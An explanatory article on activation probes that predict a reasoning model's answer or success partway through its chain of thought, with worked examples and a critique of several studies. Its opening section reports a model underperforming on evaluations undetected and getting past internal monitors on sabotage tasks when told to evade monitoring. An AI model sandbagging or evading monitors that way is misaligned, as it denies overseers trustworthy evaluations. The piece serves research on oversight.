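# Probes on the reasoning traces of language models, and whether they carry over to other models

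## What is a probe on a reasoning trace, and why read one partway through?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. The whole chain of thought is called the reasoning trace, and it can run to many thousands of words. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers the model computes internally while writing and estimates something from them, such as whether the trace will lead to a correct answer. Researchers build the probe separately, without changing the model.

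People want probes because the written trace can leave out what the model has already settled on. This matters for safety because developers monitor their models partly by having a second language model read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that its trace reveals less about its conduct. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, that it saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security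 restrictions overall. It still concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Probes are one such technique, though OpenAI does not name them there. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worry more about the future, when they fear other companies will extend Astra's design until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### What a probe reads

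A language model handles text as tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector before passing it on. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design most current language models follow. Each Transformer layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector on its own.

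The smaller of the two reasoning models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 24 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 2,880 numbers per token. The card reports that the model writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A trace of that length produces about 480,000 hidden states, or about 1.4 billion numbers. A simple probe reads only a tiny part of this, often the hidden state of a single token at a single layer.

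Each token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In every layer, the model sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The hidden state at token 500 of a trace therefore depends only on the question and the trace up to and including that token, no matter how much the model writes afterwards.

So a probe that predicts the final answer from token 500 can use only what the model has computed by then. Its accuracy is also limited because models usually pick each next token with some randomness, and two runs that share their first 500 tokens can end differently.

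### The linear probe

The simplest and most common kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label is true, for example that the trace will end in a correct answer. Suppose a toy model's hidden states have three entries, and training the probe has produced w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2) and b = 0.1. If the hidden state at some token is h = (2, −1, 0.5), then w·h = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. Adding b gives 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65. A few hundred tokens later, the hidden state might be (−1, 1, 1). With the same w and b, the sum is now −1.4 and the probability is about 0.20.

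To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from many traces whose outcome they know and let an optimiser adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the outcomes as well as possible. The language model's weights stay frozen. For the smaller gpt-oss model, training sets 2,881 numbers in the probe, compared with roughly 20.9 billion in the model. If the label has several values, such as the options A to D of an exam question, the probe has one set of weights per option and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

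Probing predates reasoning models by several years. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied it to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate in identifying images fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

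Alain and Bengio also reported that in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights brought a probe's error down from 8% to 2%. The random layers transformed the images in a way that made the digits easier for a linear probe to tell apart. A good probe score therefore need not reflect anything the network learned in training. Belinkov's review adds that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it.

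### How to score a probe

A probe's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right, should be compared with what guessing would achieve. On questions with four options, random guessing gets 25%. *Reasoning Theater*, the interpretability company Goodfire's summary of its own experiments, reports that linear probes reading one token at a time predicted a model's final multiple-choice answer with at most 31.85% accuracy, which is too low to be of much use. Attention probes, which pool the hidden states of many tokens, reached 87.98%. The baseline also changes when one label is more common than the others. If a model solves 80% of its problems, a probe that always predicts success is 80% accurate without using any information from the trace.

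AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a measure that avoids the problem of lopsided data. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Say two traces that succeeded got scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two that failed got 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one success and one failure, the probe ranks all but 0.6 and 0.7 correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

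AUROC looks only at the order of the scores. Halve every score in that example and it is still 0.75, although the probabilities now mean something quite different. Anyone who wants to act on the number itself, for instance by stopping a run once the probe reaches 0.95, needs calibration as well: among the cases to which the probe gives 0.8, about 80 in 100 should turn out true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by stated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average probability and the actual frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

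ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |actual frequency − average stated probability|

Suppose a probe makes 100 predictions. For 60 of them it outputs a probability of about 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) come true, a gap of 0.1. For the other 40 it outputs about 0.3, and 12 (30%) come true, a gap of 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A low calibration error isn't enough on its own either. If 70% of traces succeed and the probe outputs 0.7 for every trace, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. A claim about a probe is much easier to judge with both figures.

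### What "partway through" means

The state of a run partway through is a property of the run at a given token. One such property is the answer the model favours, meaning the one it would most probably give if it had to stop and answer at that token. Another is the chance of success. If we restarted the model a hundred times from token 500 of the same trace and 70 of the continuations reached the right answer, the chance of success at that token would be about 0.7. An arithmetic slip at token 800 might lower it to 0.2, and a correction at token 1,200 might raise it again.

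The difficulty of the question, by contrast, doesn't change during the trace. A probe that has only learned to tell hard questions from easy ones can still score well above chance, but it will not detect the slip. Reading partway through is useful mostly because the state changes, and because after a reading at token 500 someone can still stop the run or have it checked.

A probe can be trained to predict the answer a model favours partway through, its final answer, or whether that final answer is correct. For example, a model may favour B at token 500 and finish on C when the correct answer is D. A probe trained on one of these targets may not predict the others well.

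### Probes, forced answers and text monitors

A probe is one of several ways to assess a run in progress. In *Reasoning Theater*, the paper behind Goodfire's summary, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with two other methods on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used each method to predict, from the opening part of a trace, which option the model would finally choose.

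The probe can use the hidden states up to the chosen token. Training it requires labelled traces, but running it afterwards takes very little compute and does not change the model's output.

Forced answering needs no training. Researchers cut the trace at some point, insert a prompt that demands an immediate answer, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. The answer can draw on every layer's hidden states for the text so far, and the model gets a few more steps of computation before the letter appears. However, the model would not normally encounter an abrupt demand for an answer in the middle of its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why forced answering did worse, relative to probes, on smaller models. Forced answering also measures the answer the model would give now, while a probe trained on final answers predicts the answer the model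 will end with.

A text monitor is a second language model that reads only the trace's text. Boppana and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the trace so far had committed to an answer. They let it reply "N/A" to discourage it from solving the question itself. If the probe correctly predicts the final answer while the monitor still replies "N/A", the hidden states contain information that this monitor did not find in the text.

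Some papers use "probing" to mean forced answering, which doesn't involve reading the model's hidden states. For example, in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at every tenth of its length, fed the partial trace back into the model with a marker that ends the reasoning, let the model produce one token, and recorded the probability of each answer letter.

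On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy across five models rose from 30.8–42.3% with no reasoning to 49.0–73.1% with the full trace, although between 7% and 11% of the questions went from right to wrong. Across this benchmark and a second, broader one, full traces added 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and a trace from another question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0. Shuffling the trace's own tokens left a gain of 0.3 to 10.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the trace's content about the question, and little from its length or style.

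Results from Qwen3-8B illustrate the weakness of forced answers. The model's accuracy dropped sharply over the last tenth of the trace. Ballon and colleagues attribute this to a formatting command for boxing the answer, which appeared in 27% of the model's traces and made it more likely to output the letter A next. The drop seems to reflect a fault in how the answer was elicited more than a change in the reasoning.

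Ballon and colleagues also gave a second, usually stronger model partial traces that had led the first model to a wrong answer. Given the first fifth of such a trace on GPQA Diamond, the second model answered correctly in 20.8–34.1% of cases when it had to answer immediately, and in 42.9–68.1% when it could continue reasoning. This experiment transferred text between models, not a probe.

The methods require different kinds of access. A text monitor needs only the trace. Forced answering requires the ability to cut a trace and insert words into it. A probe needs the hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not normally supply. Unless a developer makes an exception, outside researchers can therefore probe only models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on those terms, with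 their full chain of thought, so Boppana and colleagues could record activations from every layer at every token. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with Astra, which came out thirteen months later, so outsiders cannot directly test whether findings from the open models hold for it.

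## How is such a probe built?

To build a probe, researchers generate traces, cut them into steps, label the steps, extract hidden states, train the classifier, choose a layer and test the result on new questions. An invented example can go through the whole procedure. A shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. A model has to choose the final price from A ($76), B ($80), C ($84) and D ($100), and it writes a trace of five paragraphs:

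1. The price starts at $80. It rises by 25% and then falls by 20%.
2. Up 25 and down 20 is a net rise of 5%, so the price ends at $84.
3. Wait, the 20% comes off the raised price, not off the $80.
4. The raised price is 80 × 1.25 = 100. A cut of 20% leaves 100 × 0.8 = 80, so the answer is $80.
5. Let me double-check by working backwards. 80 / 0.8 = 100 and 100 / 1.25 = 80, so it is B.

B is correct. The trace goes wrong in paragraph 2 and recovers in paragraph 4.

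### Generating the traces

A probe needs traces from many questions. Boppana and colleagues used 5,280 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam benchmark, and tested on 528 of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained on at most 1,000 questions from each of four sets of mathematics and logic problems.

Researchers rarely keep every trace, and what they discard affects what the probe can learn. Zhang and colleagues discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which for one of their models left only 25 of the 30 test problems from the 2025 AIME competition. Runs that long may well be in trouble, so this filter probably removes some of the failures most worth catching. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, kept only traces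 that ended in the right answer, on questions the model usually got wrong without reasoning. This suited their aim of finding the steps that matter, but their data contains no failed runs for a probe to learn from.

### Cutting a trace into steps

The simplest way to split a trace is at blank lines, which divides the invented trace into five steps. Boppana and colleagues did this for their step-by-step analysis. Paragraphs are easy to find, but their number and size depend on how a model writes.

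Zhang and colleagues wanted every chunk of a trace to contain an answer. They started a new chunk at any paragraph with one of seven keywords, including "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check", then merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest one that had one. This divides the invented trace into three chunks: paragraphs 1 and 2, which end at $84; paragraphs 3 and 4, which end at $80; and paragraph 5. For five of their models, chunks averaged about 270 to 380 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1,240 to 1,840 on AIME.

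This method works only if the model uses one of those words when it changes course. If paragraph 3 had begun "But the 20% comes off", the first chunk would have run on to paragraph 4 and contained two different answers. The method is also awkward to use on a live run, because the end of a chunk is known only when the next keyword appears.

Nikankin and colleagues split the trace at blank lines and after any full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or new line. This gives eight steps in the example. Splitting by sentence locates an event more precisely than splitting by paragraph, but the rule also splits after abbreviations and list numbers. Changing a single sentence also often has no measurable effect on the answer, which makes sentences hard to label by experiment.

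### Labelling the steps

Four common ways of labeling the five paragraphs would give quite different results. The deletion row applies when the model can't solve the problem without working it out and researchers delete one paragraph at a time.

| Label source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | B | B | B | B | B |
| Correctness of the chunk's answer | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
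| Effect of deleting the paragraph | none | none | none | none | none |
| Kind of step | ordinary | ordinary | backtracking | ordinary | ordinary |

The final answer is the easiest label to obtain. Boppana and colleagues used the letter the model eventually chose, which doesn't require an answer key. The label B is right for all five paragraphs as a prediction of the final answer, but it is probably wrong as a description of the model's state at paragraph 2, where the model would most likely have said C. Researchers can also label a trace by whether its final answer is correct. Every step of the trace again gets the same label, and a probe can do well just by telling easy questions from hard ones.

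Labels based on intermediate answers follow the trace more closely. Zhang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the chunks and the correct answer, and had it extract each chunk's answer and mark it right or wrong. Gemini can misread a chunk. It also checks only the value, so a chunk that reaches $80 through two errors that cancel out counts as right. To probe the middle of chunks, Zhang and colleagues gave each paragraph the label of the next answer, so paragraph 1 of the example would count as wrong even though it contains no error.

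Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Nikankin and colleagues deleted steps and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. They preferred deletion to replacement because a substitute sentence might itself change the answer. The main source of error with deletion is redundancy. If we delete either paragraph 4 or paragraph 5, the other still leads to $80, so both look dispensable even though the trace needs at least one of them. Nikankin and colleagues dealt with this by removing steps cumulatively. They also left borderline steps unlabelled, which gives cleaner labels but makes the probe's task easier than it would be on a whole trace.

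Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. Without changing the text, they then copied one hidden state from the reasoning run into the last position of the direct run, at the same layer, and let the model continue. If the answer was correct, they labelled that state a success.

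This gives every token its own label, but it takes a lot of compute. Labelling the states of Llama 3.1 8B took about 1.77 million runs at each of three layers, one per state. Some replacements may also succeed by chance. On six tasks with only two possible answers, 46% of the replacements in Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded, compared with 22% on the other tasks.

Finally, a second model can label each reasoning step by type. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations. They compared these labels with their probe's readings but did not train a probe on them. Their instructions to Gemini gave "Wait" as an example of backtracking and "But wait" as an example of reconsidering, so the two categories are hard to tell apart. Such labels also depend heavily on wording, so a probe trained on them could score well just by detecting the word "wait".

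### Choosing which hidden states to read

Researchers can extract hidden states from a finished trace by running the whole text through the model again. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the second pass reproduces the original states, apart from rounding. The prompt must also match the original, which is why Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed.

Keeping every state takes a lot of storage. The 1.4 billion numbers from one long trace of the smaller gpt-oss model fill about 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thousand such traces would fill about 2.8 terabytes. Many probes therefore read only a selection or a summary of the states.

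Zhang and colleagues kept one hidden state per chunk, taken from the chunk's last token at the model's last layer. That token can attend to the whole chunk and everything before it, and it comes at or soon after the answer. In the invented trace, the first reading would come at the end of paragraph 2, just after "$84".

Averaging over all the tokens of a step makes more sense when the label isn't tied to one moment. A single hidden state does carry information from earlier tokens, but in compressed form, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling recovers information that no single position keeps. For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether we average the hidden states first or score each token and average the scores:

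(1/n) Σ w·h_s = w·((1/n) Σ h_s)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled probe as an average of token scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also scores each token, and shows the scores as a heatmap over the text. Averaging the tokens' hidden states first, then scoring the average, saves storage. Either way, each token in a 200-token step gets a weight of 1/200, even if it is the only one that carries the signal.

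Nikankin and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each step and joined the averages from all layers into one long vector. For the smaller gpt-oss model, 24 layers of 2,880 numbers make a vector of 69,120. They tested several designs on HARP, a set of hard mathematics problems, using equal numbers of important and removable steps so that guessing would be 50% accurate. For this model, a linear probe was 73.0% accurate when they averaged over the layers too and 75.0% when they joined them. A small neural network with 128 hidden units reached 80.0% on the joined layers. No single layer matched the joined version.

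That network is more accurate, but it has about 8.8 million weights, while a linear probe on one averaged vector has 2,881 trainable parameters. The larger probe has far more capacity to memorise its training data, or to compute something that the model itself had not.

### The attention probe

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. It has two learned vectors: a query, which determines how much each token counts, and a value, which determines what the token contributes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the formula as

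score = softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v

where A is a table of hidden states with one row per token, θ_q is the query and θ_v is the value. Token by token, this means:

weight of token s = exp(θ_q·h_s) / Σ_j exp(θ_q·h_j)

score = Σ_s (weight of token s) × (θ_v·h_s)

Suppose a probe estimates the probability that the model will finally choose C, using just two tokens from paragraph 2 of the invented trace, "84" and "the". If the query gives them scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 and 1/8.39 ≈ 0.12, since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1. If the value vector gives them values of 1.5 and −1, the weighted total is 0.88 × 1.5 − 0.12 × 1 = 1.20, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.77. With equal weights, the total would be 0.25 and the probability about 0.56.

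The token "80" at the end of paragraph 4 adds a query score of 3 and a value of −2. The earlier hidden states are fixed, so their query scores stay at 2 and 0. But the new token gets a weight of 0.71, which reduces the earlier weights to about 0.26 and 0.04. The total falls to −1.06 and the probability of C to 0.26. The probe can therefore revise its estimate as the trace grows, as long as later evidence gets a high enough query score to outweigh the earlier tokens. For a question with four options, the probe has one value vector per option.

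*ReLope* (2026), a paper about deciding which model should handle a question, starts the probe's query near zero. All tokens get almost the same weight at first, so the probe begins close to mean pooling and learns during training to give some tokens more weight than others.

Boppana and colleagues credit their attention probe to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and apply it to the whole trace up to the point being probed. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the attention probe reached 88% accuracy and their single-token linear probe reached 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%. The linear probe's small advantage over this baseline appeared only in the second half of the layers and towards the very end of the traces.

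The model might not keep its answer in the hidden state of every token. A single-token linear probe has to apply the same weights to every token, whether it is "84", "the" or a comma. An attention probe can search the whole prefix for the few tokens where the answer is easy to read.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from the two figures. Boppana and colleagues searched for good training settings for the attention probe and used the same ones for the linear probe. With a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of the best setting, 0.001, the attention probe itself fell to about 25.5%, so a linear probe with its own settings might have done better. The attention probe also saw more tokens and could weight them. A linear probe on the plain average of the prefix would have separated the effects of these two advantages, but they did not include one as a baseline.

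Linear probes can do well when they always read the same kind of place in the trace. The probes that Zhang and colleagues trained always read the end of a chunk that has just given an answer, so they only have to classify that answer as right or wrong. For each of 24 combinations of model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks, then kept the smallest of the ten most accurate on validation data. The probe they kept was linear in 15 of the 24 cases.

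A probe doesn't have to read from a fixed place in the text, though. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes on single tokens from anywhere in the chain and reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Their label records what happens when the same hidden state is put into another run, so the state the probe reads must contain the relevant information. By contrast, a label such as a final answer of B applies to the whole trace, and the hidden state at an arbitrary token may contain no information about it. However, both models are ordinary instruction-following models with chains of at most 400 tokens, so the result may not hold for long reasoning traces.

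### Training on prefixes and unbalanced labels

A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to detect the stated conclusion, such as "so it is B" in paragraph 5, and would then be of little use before that point. Boppana and colleagues avoided this by cutting the training traces at random points and training the probe to predict the final answer from the part before the cut. One round of training might use the invented trace through paragraph 4, and another only the first two paragraphs.

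The label is B for both versions, although the shorter one points to C. Over many traces, the probe does best on prefixes like this one if its probabilities match how often the model leaves such slips uncorrected. If 60% of them go uncorrected, the probe should give C a probability of about 0.6. After training, Boppana and colleagues ran the probe on every prefix of each test trace to get an estimate that changes as the trace goes on.

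Another problem is that one label is often much more common than the other. Strong models get most of their intermediate answers right, so a probe can reach a low training error while hardly learning to recognise the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues changed how much each kind of example counts:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [w α y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

N is the number of chunks, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probe's probability that the answer is right. The weight w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is a setting the researchers can adjust. If 80 of 100 chunks have right answers, then w = 20/80 = 0.25, and with α = 1 those 80 chunks together count as much as the other 20.

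Weighting like this can damage calibration. The probe trains as if half the answers were right, so it will tend to output about 0.5 for a chunk that gives it no useful information, even if 80% of the answers are actually right. The choice of α can undo this. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 3 and selected among them partly on accuracy. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, 71% of the GSM8K training chunks had right answers, so w was about 0.41. They selected α = 3, which made each right chunk count about 1.2 times as much as a wrong one, so the final loss was almost unweighted.

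Researchers can also discard examples of the more common label until both labels are equally frequent. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for training, since on average only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B were successes, but they tested on all states in their natural proportions. Nikankin and colleagues balanced the test data as well, so their accuracy figures apply to data in which half the steps are important, unlike the real traces on which a monitor would be used.

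### Splitting by question and choosing a layer

Hidden states from one trace are strongly correlated because they share a question and much of their context, so two neighbouring tokens provide much less evidence than two independent examples would. Suppose a random split puts paragraph 3 of the invented trace in the test set and the other four paragraphs in the training set, with the final answer as the label. The probe can learn to associate hidden states from the question about the $80 price with the label B. It will then classify paragraph 3 correctly even if it has learned nothing about how the model represents its answer.

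Even a linear probe has enough parameters to memorise in this way. With 2,880 weights and a constant, it can fit any pattern of yes/no labels on up to 2,881 points, unless the points are aligned in special ways. If the states from each question lie close together, it could memorise an arbitrary label for each of 1,000 questions.

The remedy is to keep all of a question's traces on the same side of the split. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions of each task into five folds. For each fold, they trained a probe on the other four and tested it on that one. Their 1.77 million states per layer from Llama came from 9,120 questions, and the number of questions is a better guide to how much independent evidence they had.

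Zhang and colleagues tested on separate questions but split the remaining chunks at random into training and validation sets. Chunks from one trace could therefore end up in both sets. This may have led them to choose a worse probe, but it can't have inflated their test scores. Nikankin and colleagues describe an 80/20 split over steps, don't mention keeping each question's steps together, and report the best accuracy on the evaluation data over 30 passes through the training data. Their figures may therefore be somewhat too high. Memorising questions would help their probe less than it would help a probe for final answers, because one trace contains both important and removable steps.

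The choice of layer needs separate data too. Researchers often train one probe per layer and report the best, but with dozens of layers, the one that scores highest on a particular set of questions will do so partly by luck. The clean solution is to train on one group of questions, choose the layer and settings on a second, and report the accuracy on a third. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for the setting that penalises large weights. They held out one of five folds, then trained on three of the remaining four and scored on the fourth, rotating until each of the four had been scored once. After picking the best value, they retrained on all four and scored the fifth.

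Boppana and colleagues used test accuracy to choose which settings and layer to report. This can't explain the 56-point gap between their attention and linear probes, because the attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28% even at its best layer. But the best setting's lead of 1.9 points over the next best may be luck, since an accuracy near 88% on 528 test questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

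Boppana and colleagues got these figures by averaging accuracy over all positions within each question and then over questions, so that long traces didn't count for more than short ones. Suppose the invented trace were in the test set and the probe predicted C after each of the first two paragraphs and B after the other three. The probe would get 60% if scored once per paragraph, even though C was quite possibly the model's leading answer at paragraph 2.

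## Can a probe tell partway through whether the reasoning will succeed?

A probe can often detect whether an answer the model has just written is right. Predicting the outcome before any answer appears is harder, and a 2026 attempt to identify runs that would never finish did little better than chance.

### Checking an intermediate answer

Zhang and colleagues tested six open reasoning models. DeepSeek had made five by training Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K, AIME, MATH (a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). Zhang and colleagues used a separate probe for each combination of model and dataset, 24 in all. Each probe read the end of a chunk and estimated the probability that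 the chunk's answer was right.

On new questions from the same dataset, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 (R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the logic puzzles) to over 0.9 (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME). The 0.67 is in Zhang and colleagues' table, although they write that the probes scored above 0.7. Probes on the same Llama model reached 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME. Probes generally did better on larger models. They also did better on mathematics than on logic, perhaps because the models had seen more mathematics in training.

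Accuracy can be misleading when most answers have the same label. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B was 83% accurate, but it labelled nearly every answer as right, so labelling all of them right would have been about as accurate. On AIME, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 85% accurate, but only 37% of the answers it labelled right were right, and it found only 38% of the right ones. These figures imply that about 12% of the test answers were right, so labelling every answer wrong would have been about 88% accurate. The probe's AUROC of 0.80 shows that its ranking was still informative. The clearest success is the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, which was 91% accurate, compared with about 53% for always choosing the more common label. However, this result is based on 104 chunks from 25 problems.

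The probes were mostly well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues describe the expected calibration error as below 0.1, but their table has two values of 0.13 and one of 0.14. Two of those three come from AIME, where the small test set makes any estimate noisy. The lowest error was 0.01, for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K.

Training a model on long reasoning traces seems to make correctness easier for a probe to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family as R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It classified MATH answers much less well than the reasoning model's probe and had a higher calibration error. Because the chat model gives only one answer per question, they also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone. Some of the gap may still come from the amount of training data, since a thousand questions gave a thousand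 examples from the chat model but 6,259 chunks from the reasoning model.

### Moving to a different kind of problem

Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on datasets other than the ones they came from. These are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with AUROC first and calibration error second:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
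| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.31 against 0.10. A likely reason is that the model is right much less often on AIME. In the KnowLogic training data, 44% of chunks had right answers, compared with about 12% in the AIME test data. A probe trained on data with the higher rate will tend to give probabilities that are too high on AIME, but this need not change how it ranks the answers.

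The ranking is enough for choosing the best of ten sampled answers, but stopping runs whenever the probability passes 0.85 would mean accepting many wrong answers on AIME. Rescaling the probabilities with some labelled answers from the new dataset should fix much of the problem without changing the ranking.

Sometimes the ranking fails too. The GSM8K probe scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.55 on GSM8K, although both are sets of mathematics problems and GSM8K is the easier one. The appendix also covers the other five models, but its scores for probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on are nearly identical across those models, which conflicts with the main results. The gains and losses listed for those models are therefore unreliable, though the scores on new datasets do differ from model to model.

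### How early the signal appears

All these readings come after the model has written an answer. Zhang and colleagues looked earlier, reading R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden state at the end of each paragraph in its MATH traces to predict whether the chunk's upcoming answer would be right. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points below that at 10% of the way through a chunk, 10 points below at the halfway mark and 5 points below at 95%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the chunk. Calibration error reached its minimum of 0.03 sooner, at around 60%.

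Always predicting "right" would have been at least about as accurate as the probe through the first half of a chunk. About 77% of the model's MATH training chunks had right answers, and the precision and recall of its main probe imply roughly 70% for the test chunks. Accuracy may understate what the probe had learned, because Zhang and colleagues gave right answers less weight in training, which makes a probe more likely to predict "wrong". AUROC also rose as the reasoning neared the answer.

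In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tried to predict the final outcome from the opening tokens of the trace. David ran Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on 750 easy and 750 hard MATH questions, and applied a linear probe to the pooled hidden states of the last four tokens at various points. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. A baseline that used the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token never got above an AUROC of 0.59.

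The model can't have done much mathematics in four tokens, so the probe must rely mostly on what the model computed from the question, and that may include the question's difficulty. The model solved 85.1% of the easy questions and 32.1% of the hard ones. This means that about 73% of its successes, but only 18% of its failures, were on easy questions. A classifier that knew only whether each question was easy or hard would have had

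AUROC = (1 + 0.73 − 0.18) / 2 ≈ 0.77

Much of the 0.84 could therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones. The probe did find more than that, since it scored 0.77 among the easy questions and 0.72 among the hard ones. By token 32 these scores had risen to 0.84 and 0.76.

David also cut every run off at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. The limit is short for a reasoning model. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, a single chunk of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning on MATH averaged 615 tokens. If runs that reached the limit without an answer counted as failures, the probe may partly have predicted how long the solution would be.

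In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) made their first prediction before the model had written anything. They used two ordinary instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three sets of mathematics problems: AQuA (algebra with multiple-choice options), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (competition problems). They balanced the data so that half the runs succeeded and guessing would be 50% accurate. A small neural network that read the last token of the prompt was 60.0% to 76.4% accurate at predicting whether a run would succeed.

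For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the words alone. Its accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 69.1%. The probe was more accurate on all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

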